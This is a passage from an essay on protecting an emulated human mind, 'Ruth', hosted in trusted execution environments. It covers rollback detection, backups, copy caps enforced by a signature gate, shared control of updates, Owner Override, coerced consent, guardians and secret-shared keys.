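The commenter who suggested using a blockchain against rewinding also thought Ruth could use it to work out the date. She would post a message and watch other people's blocks arrive after it to estimate how fast she was running. Newspapers could post their articles there too, so a host could not show different residents different histories without forging a blockchain for each.

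The host can still show her an old ledger, or one it has made itself. *Ekiden* (2018), a system that connects enclaves to a blockchain, includes a test for this. The enclave gives the host a random number to publish and starts a timer. It accepts the ledger only if $n$ blocks confirm the number within a time

$$t \le \epsilon\, n\, \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the normal interval between blocks and $\epsilon$ allows for delays. With 80 blocks and $\epsilon = 1.6$, an attacker with a quarter of the network's computing power would need an average of $2^{112}$ attempts at the ledger's puzzle to forge a proof. An honest ledger would fail about once in 500,000 tests. On Bitcoin, 80 blocks take about 13 hours, or a year and a half for someone running at a thousand times human speed. The test also needs a reliable timer. If the host slowed Ruth's clock tenfold, a forger would have ten times as long.

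In *Total Eclipse of the Enclave*, Zheng, Tran and Arden propose that the enclave check the ledger continuously. A forger with little computing power produces blocks slowly, and the network's rules respond by lowering the difficulty of the puzzle that must be solved to make each block. The enclave therefore watches for a fall in difficulty. On nearly 11 million past Ethereum blocks, the method raised between 2 and 23 false alarms, depending on its settings. Ethereum stopped using such puzzles in 2022, so Ruth would need another ledger or another test.

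The enclave shuts down when the alarm goes off. This protects a payment program, but it would let Ruth's host stop her just by withholding blocks. Zheng and colleagues point out that cryptography can protect a message's contents but cannot guarantee its delivery.

### Restoring Ruth from a backup

*Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) concludes that, without extra hardware, no method can both let an enclave recover smoothly from crashes and prevent the host from rewinding it. Even with a hardware counter, somebody has to decide when an old state may run again.

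Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (*It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, 2025) built a system that allows a return to an earlier state if a policy authorises it. A separate protected program checks the request and records who made it and why, in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. They tested it on software releases, where it added less than a second to simple jobs and under 5 per cent to long ones. Ruth's policy might allow a restoration only if four of five trustees agreed that her main instance was lost. She could read the log afterwards to learn how often they had restored her.

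Ruth's trustees would also need a reliable list of her backups. Burke and colleagues describe an attack in which a host presents an old list that was genuine when signed. The trustees might then restore her from a ten-year-old copy, believing no later one existed. The system prevents this by tying the list to the latest count, which the trustees would have to keep outside the host's building.

The trustees' hardest task is telling whether Ruth is lost or only cut off. *Paralysis Proofs* (Zhang, Daian and colleagues) addresses a similar problem for people who share control of cryptocurrency. If one of three owners disappears, the others post a public challenge on a blockchain. If the missing owner does not answer within a set number of blocks, two signatures are enough to move the money. This is safe because the missing owner can probably reach the blockchain through some honest connection.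 Ruth can connect only through her host's cable, so she might be alive and unable to answer.

If the trustees restored her too soon, there could be two Ruths. To prevent this, her home program could pause her unless the trustees renewed her weekly permission to run, and the trustees could wait a month before starting a backup. This depends on a clock that the host cannot slow. The weekly renewal would also turn a long isolation into a pause, which many people might prefer. If the trustees always restored her on a different host, the first host would have little reason to fake her death.

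Recovery would cost her whatever she experienced after the last backup that left the building. If a backup leaves every $b$ days, she runs at $v$ times human speed, and the host deletes her without warning, she loses on average

$$L = \frac{vb}{2}$$

days of experience. Daily backups would cost her half a day at human speed, but 500 days at a thousand times human speed. If the host cuts the cable first, she also loses everything she lives through in isolation. The critic asked whether people would be content to go back to who they were ten years earlier. The friends she had made since then would remember her, but she would not know them.

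The table shows how far each kind of protection would go by itself. "Prevented" means a host could not commit the act even if it were willing to accept any punishment. The enclave column includes a home program and a trusted counter. Inspection includes signed reports from residents and searches of the host's other computers. Law means contracts and courts without those reports or searches. The threat of punishment may deter a host from any of these acts, even those marked "untouched".

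| What the host does | Enclave | Cryptography | Inspection | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads or edits the mind | Prevented | Prevented | Made detectable | Untouched |
| Rewinds the mind to try new inputs | Prevented | Untouched without extra hardware | Made detectable | Untouched |
| Deletes the mind or pauses it forever | Untouched | Untouched | Made detectable | Made detectable, if friends notice the silence |
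| Slows the mind down | Made detectable, with a reliable clock | Untouched without an outside clock | Made detectable | Untouched |
| Cuts off communication | Made detectable | Made detectable | Made detectable | Made detectable, if friends notice the silence |
| Withholds some genuine messages | Made detectable, if a later message arrives | Made detectable, if a later message arrives | Made detectable | Untouched |
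| Impersonates a friend whose key is safe | Prevented | Prevented | Made detectable | Untouched |
| Impersonates a stranger, or a friend whose key it has stolen | Untouched | Untouched | Made detectable | Untouched |
| Persuades the person to give up secrets | Untouched | Untouched | Made detectable, if inspectors see the conversation | Untouched |
| Trains an imitation | Untouched | Untouched | Made detectable, if inspectors find the computer | Untouched |

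## Who sets the rules inside the enclave

Ruth's home program starts a second instance of her only if she signs a request. A government might also want the program to check how many instances are running. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either give up one person, one vote or regulate how people make such minds. A guaranteed income would have a similar problem if each copy could claim it. One form of regulation is a copy cap, a limit on how many instances of one mind may run at once.

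The same enclave software that stops a host from copying Ruth would then also stop her from copying herself.

### Two conditions on one gate

Ruth's encrypted state cannot run until her key service releases its key, so every new instance has to pass through the same gate. Let $r$ be a request that names the new chip, $s$ Ruth's signature on it, $n$ the number of her instances already running, and $N$ the cap. The gate opens only if

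$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk_{\text{Ruth}},\; r,\; s) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad n < N$$

| | Below the cap | Cap reached |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth is willing and signs | A new instance starts | Nothing starts, against Ruth's wishes |
| Ruth is unwilling and does not sign | Nothing starts, which protects Ruth | Nothing starts, for both reasons |

Ruth and the law conflict only when she wants another instance and has reached the cap. If she doesn't want another, she need not start one just because the cap allows it. The cap can also protect her, because a thief who stole her signing key still could not start more instances than the cap allows. Neither her permission nor the cap can make anybody run her. In *Secure homes for digital people*, Christiano likewise says that he can permit a second copy of himself but cannot force anyone to run it.

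An enclave cannot detect what is running elsewhere, so someone else has to count the instances of each mind. A public registrar could list the chips on which each mind runs and sign a permit for every new instance. Removing an instance from the list is harder, because a host that cuts the power leaves no proof that the instance has ended. Permits that expired unless the registrar renewed them would keep the list accurate, but they would also let the registrar switch people off. Petrie and colleagues note that withholding a renewal is the only reliable remote off-switch, since a machine's owner can block a stop signal. Ruth would be safer if the gate checked permits only when an instance started, even if some instances stayed on the list for a while after they had ended.

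The gate also has to distinguish moving from copying. If Ruth had reached her cap and the gate counted a move as a new instance, she could not leave a host she had begun to distrust. The registrar should therefore replace the old chip with the new one on its list once the old home program has erased its copy of her.

The cap fails if Ruth can obtain a readable copy of herself, because she could then run it on any number of ordinary computers. Her home program would therefore have to deny her access to her own code, a restriction that Christiano considered as a defence against persuasion. The restriction would not affect readable copies made before she entered an enclave.

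If someone evades the cap, the extra instances are people too, and deleting them to correct the number would kill them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, which would reduce the incentive to make them. That could be unfair to the copies, who did not choose how they were made, but it is much better than deletion.

### Who can change the conditions

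If the registrar alone can rewrite the gate, Ruth has no protection from the state. A government could remove the signature check, raise the cap, and make copies of her to interrogate or put to work. The chip would still be working as designed, because it would sign an accurate attestation of the new program. If Ruth alone can rewrite the gate, she can remove the cap, and someone could threaten her into doing it.

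A developer who can push updates has power over both conditions. Intel's SGX lets a program tie the key that seals its data to the program's exact fingerprint, so that a new version cannot open the old data unless the old version transfers it. The program can instead tie the key to the developer's signature, so that any program the developer signs for that purpose can open the data. Companies like this second method because it makes updates easy, but it would let the developer replace Ruth's home program with one that released her. The key to her state should therefore be tied to the exact fingerprint, and her existing home program should check who has approved an update before it transfers anything.

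Updates to the emulator need particular care, because a small change in how simulated neurons respond could make Ruth more docile without altering any of her memories. She should have to approve such updates, but she can't know in advance how an update will affect her, and afterwards she may be too changed to object. Bostrom and Shulman propose that an earlier saved state of a person could watch the effects of a modification and then approve or veto it. The copy cap would need an exception for this earlier Ruth, because she would be a second instance while she was deciding.

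### Rules that need several signatures

Two companion reports to Petrie and colleagues' proposal discuss sharing control of updates among several parties. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a processor that accepts an update only if $k$ of $n$ parties sign it, so that no single party can impose excessive restrictions. Suppose the parties are Ruth, the registrar and the chipmaker, and any two can approve an update. The registrar and the chipmaker could then remove Ruth's right to refuse copying, and Ruth and the chipmaker could remove the cap. Ruth therefore needs a veto over changes to the consent condition, and the registrar needs one over changes to the cap.

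Vetoes make both good and bad changes harder to pass. Suppose there are five approvers, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being unreachable or obstructive when a useful update comes up. A rule that needs all five signatures lets the update through 59 per cent of the time, while a rule that needs any three lets it through 99 per cent of the time. If each approver also has an independent 10 per cent chance of agreeing to a harmful update, all five would sign it once in 100,000 times, and at least three would sign it about once in 117.

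*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) combines unanimous and majority approval. All the approvers must sign a new set of rules, which expires after a set period, but a majority can extend the existing set. A single approver therefore cannot stop the whole system by refusing to sign. If Ruth depended on such a system, the old rules should continue automatically when the approvers disagreed, so that her chip kept running.

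Companies already share control of enclaves in a similar way. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) describes a Microsoft system for organisations that want to use the same data without fully trusting one another. The members vote on changes to the code under a "constitution". By default a strict majority decides, but the members can add vetoes or amend the constitution itself. The companies that run the machines don't have to be given a vote. The system keeps its record of governance decisions unencrypted, so auditors can check every rule change without seeing the private data. Microsoft uses it in commercial services, which is good evidence that voting on an enclave's rules is practical. However, Howard and colleagues assume that the operators won't deliberately attack the system's availability and that the hardware manufacturer can be trusted, and Ruth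 could not safely assume either.

*TeeDAO* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to reduce dependence on one manufacturer. It spreads a service across a committee of enclaves of different types, which admits or expels machines by a vote backed by evidence, without an administrator. A committee of $3t + 1$ machines can tolerate an attacker controlling $t$ of them. The prototype used Intel's SGX and TDX and an enclave from the Chinese chipmaker Hygon. Since the attacks of 2025 affected both of Intel's designs, a committee guarding Ruth would need a wider range of manufacturers. Such a committee could run her gate, which does little computing, but not her mind.

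The committee also relies on manufacturers to list the chips that are no longer safe. A chipmaker that could not tamper with Ruth's home program might still force her to move by listing her machine's chip, or leave her in danger by omitting the chip when it knows of a flaw.

A rule that nobody can change would protect Ruth from every future registrar and chipmaker. Petrie and colleagues explain that David Dalrymple, who originated their proposal, wanted each set of rules to restrict later ones, so that no update could require a device to report to the authorities. They conclude that early versions probably could not do this. Engineers would need a formal language precise enough to define ideas such as "backdoor", and a bottom layer of software that would have to be right from the start because nobody could update it. They also doubt that the people with power over the rules would agree to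 limit that power.

They discuss a smaller set of permanent permissions, which they compare to a bill of rights, but nobody could reliably repair a mistake in those either. Suppose Ruth's gate permanently accepts one kind of digital signature. If mathematicians later break it, anyone can forge her consent, and nobody can change the gate to require a better signature. Bostrom and Shulman warn against making many specific permanent choices early, especially choices that might remove the will to reverse them. It would be safer to make only the procedure for changing the gate hard to alter, and to require a long public delay before any change that weakened Ruth's consent.

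### Owner override

None of these arrangements gives the host a vote, although the host owns the machine. Seth Schoen defended computer owners' interests in *Trusted Computing* (2003), a report for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Microsoft and an industry consortium were planning to add sealed storage and remote attestation to personal computers. Schoen welcomed much of the plan but objected that attestation treated a computer's owner as an adversary.

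At the time, a bank could ask its customers to use Microsoft's browser, but customers could set another browser to identify itself as Microsoft's. Attestation would let the bank detect this. It would also let a company shut out rival software such as Samba, a free program that can replace a Microsoft file server. Supporters of the plan replied that nobody had to provide an attestation. Schoen answered that people would face enormous pressure to provide one if websites and services turned them away without it.

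Schoen's remedy, Owner Override, would let an owner who was physically at the machine choose what it reported. A security chip keeps measurements of the loaded software in registers. In *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, an article for Linux Journal, Schoen proposes that the chip sign a report as if those registers held values the owner chose. Because the override requires physical presence, a virus could not use it, and attestation would still reveal changes made without the owner's knowledge. Schoen wrote that the companies in the consortium had so far resisted the idea.

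The Princeton CITP blog post *Fixing Trusted Computing* agreed that the override would remove most of the harm and keep most of the security. An unsigned post, *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003), disagreed and compared the override to fixing cryptographic certificates by letting anyone forge them. It also argued that sealed storage, which Schoen wanted to keep, did more than attestation to lock customers in.

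Schoen's argument is strong for a personal computer, because its owner is usually also the person whose data needs protection. But Ruth needs protection from the company that owns the data centre hosting her. With Owner Override, the company could have its chip report her approved home program while running a different one, and so obtain her key. The TEE.fail attack needed an interposer and a soldering iron to make this kind of forgery possible, whereas Owner Override would make it a standard feature. Schoen acknowledged that his proposal would disappoint developers who wanted to trust remote computers "even while distrusting their owners", but he thought the benefits were worth it. His examples of what people would lose were distributed computing projects and protection against cheating in online games.

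The loss would be far greater if people lived in the machines. Without the override, a host loses only the ability to lie about what its machine is running. It can still decline to take residents, run whatever other software it likes, and end a contract with proper notice. A landlord gives up more by letting a flat, since a tenant can usually keep the landlord out. If Ruth lives in a machine, her interest in her own mind should outweigh the host's interest in misreporting its software, even though EFF said that security architectures should put the computer owner's interests first.

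But Schoen's worry about third parties remains. He cites a hypothetical program that refuses to display any document on an authority's banned list, whatever the computer's owner wants. A registrar could similarly send out a list of banned minds, and no approved home program would start them.

One compromise would be to sell personal computers with the override and hosting machines without it, and have the manufacturer certify which kind each machine is. The law would have to forbid banks and publishers from requiring customers to use the hosting kind. A government that wanted to cap copies would still object if Ruth ran on a personal computer she owned, because she could use the override to hide extra instances from the registrar.

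Denying hosts the override could also strengthen the largest of them. Singh and colleagues studied European data protection law and concluded that enclaves favour cloud providers. Providers often charge extra for enclaves, and after a leak they can cite the enclave as evidence that someone else was at fault. If enclaves become accepted as best practice, the dominant companies will be best able to meet the standard. They will then gain more business and decide who may use their machines and for what. A law that required certified enclaves for every digital person could therefore leave Ruth with fewer hosts to choose from, and those hosts would have the most influence over what a certified home program allowed.

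### Signatures given under threat

A valid signature shows that somebody used Ruth's key, but not that she was free to refuse. A host that cannot hurt her can still threaten to delete her unless she authorises a copy. The gate could limit the damage by accepting only narrow requests, such as

$$s = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{Ruth}}(pk_{\text{new}},\; \text{task},\; \text{end date})$$

Each signature the host forced from her would then permit only one copy, on one chip, for one task, until a fixed date. The copy would be another person who could refuse to work, because it would have its own home program and could pause itself. These protections would not help much if the host were holding someone she loved hostage.

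Copies of Ruth should not all inherit her power to authorise more copies. If 50 instances had that power, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of giving in to a threat, the chance that at least one would give in would be 39 per cent. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone could experiment on exact copies to find a psychological weakness, then exploit it in all the others. Each new instance should therefore get its own key, which it could use to pause or move itself but not to make further copies. It should also be able to withdraw from the task, because Ruth agreed to the task before the copy had to live through it.

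### Consent by design

A person can also sign freely because someone has designed or selected them to agree. Bostrom and Shulman do not think it is generally wrong to give an AI particular motives. They think that a mind able to judge its own creation should be likely to approve of it, but they would avoid creating a mind that was likely to be miserable, even if it would approve.

Selection alone could produce an exploited underclass. Suppose an employer offers harsh terms to 1,000 emulations. All but one refuse, and the one who accepts also agrees to be copied whenever asked. If the number of copies doubles each day, there will be more than a billion after 30 days. All of them will have consented without being threatened, but only because they are copies of the one emulation in 1,000 who would accept the terms.

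The consent condition can't prevent this, but the copy cap can, which is the best argument that a cap could protect digital persons as well as voters and taxpayers. A developer might get round the cap by making a million slightly different compliant minds, each with its own cap. The registrar would then have to count minds that shared an origin, and decide how different two minds must be before they count separately. Bostrom and Shulman therefore also want to regulate who creates minds and how, to prevent the creation of minds that would not have good enough lives, which can't be done by checking a signature and a number.

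### Keys for minds that cannot hold their own

Emulated dogs, emulated infants and people whose scans went badly wrong cannot sign requests, so somebody else has to hold their keys. The developer has the keys at first, but it may profit from copying the emulations. The registrar is also a poor choice, because holding the keys would give it control of both conditions on the gate.

A better arrangement might use three guardians independent of both, such as someone who knows the mind well, a welfare organisation and a person appointed by a court. Any two could refuse to let their ward be copied, move the ward to another host, or ask for an inspection that reported a single bit. The home program should not let them authorise copying for profit, and their pay should not depend on how many instances were running.

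Some wards will become able to hold their own keys. The makers of TEE_HEE programmed its enclave to hand the agent's credentials to humans after seven days, and a guardian's home program could likewise hand a key to the ward on a fixed date. But the ward might not be ready by then, or might be ready sooner. A test of competence would give power to the examiner, and guardians who enjoyed their position might keep finding reasons to postpone it. An adult like Ruth should hold her own key from when she first wakes, unless someone can show a court that she is unable to use it.

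### When keys are lost

If everyone loses the key to Ruth's state, her file becomes noise, and she is dead unless another copy exists. The unsigned critic of 2003 warned that data locked to one computer may be unrecoverable if the computer breaks, and complained that the industry had no workable plan for moving such data to a replacement. Secret sharing among trustees can guard her key against loss as well as theft. In a simple version of a method by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, Ruth hides her key $K$ in the equation of a line,

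$$f(x) = K + ax$$

where $a$ is a random number and all the arithmetic is done modulo a large prime. Trustee number $i$ receives $f(i)$. Any two trustees can work out the line and find $K$, but one trustee alone learns nothing about it. A curve with more random terms can require three trustees or more.

Over decades, thieves might collect enough shares one at a time. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues' system refreshes the shares. In the simple version, the trustees jointly generate a random line through zero, $g(x) = bx$, and trustee $i$ adds $g(i)$ to their share. The new shares still give $K$, but a share stolen before the refresh cannot be combined with one stolen afterwards. For this to work, the trustees must delete their old shares. The system can also rebuild a missing share, which matters even more for someone who hopes to live a long time. Suppose any three of five shares can recover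 Ruth's key, and each share has a 2 per cent chance of being lost each year. The chance of recovering the key after 50 years is only 26 per cent if nobody replaces lost shares, but about 99.6 per cent if the trustees replace them every year.

If Ruth lost her signing key, she would survive but could no longer approve a copy or a move. Her trustees could give her a new key, but dishonest trustees could use the same power to impersonate her while she still had the old key. When Howard and colleagues' system recovers from a disaster, it returns with a new cryptographic identity, so its users can see that it was recovered. Ruth's friends should also be able to see that her key is new, and the trustees should have to announce the change and wait in case she objects with the old key.

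The registrar could also lose its key, or disappear along with the government that ran it. If Ruth's home program always required a permit signed by the registrar, she could then never be restored from a backup or move to another host. The program should let her trustees approve moves and restorations once the registrar has not responded for a fixed period, while still blocking any increase in the number of instances.
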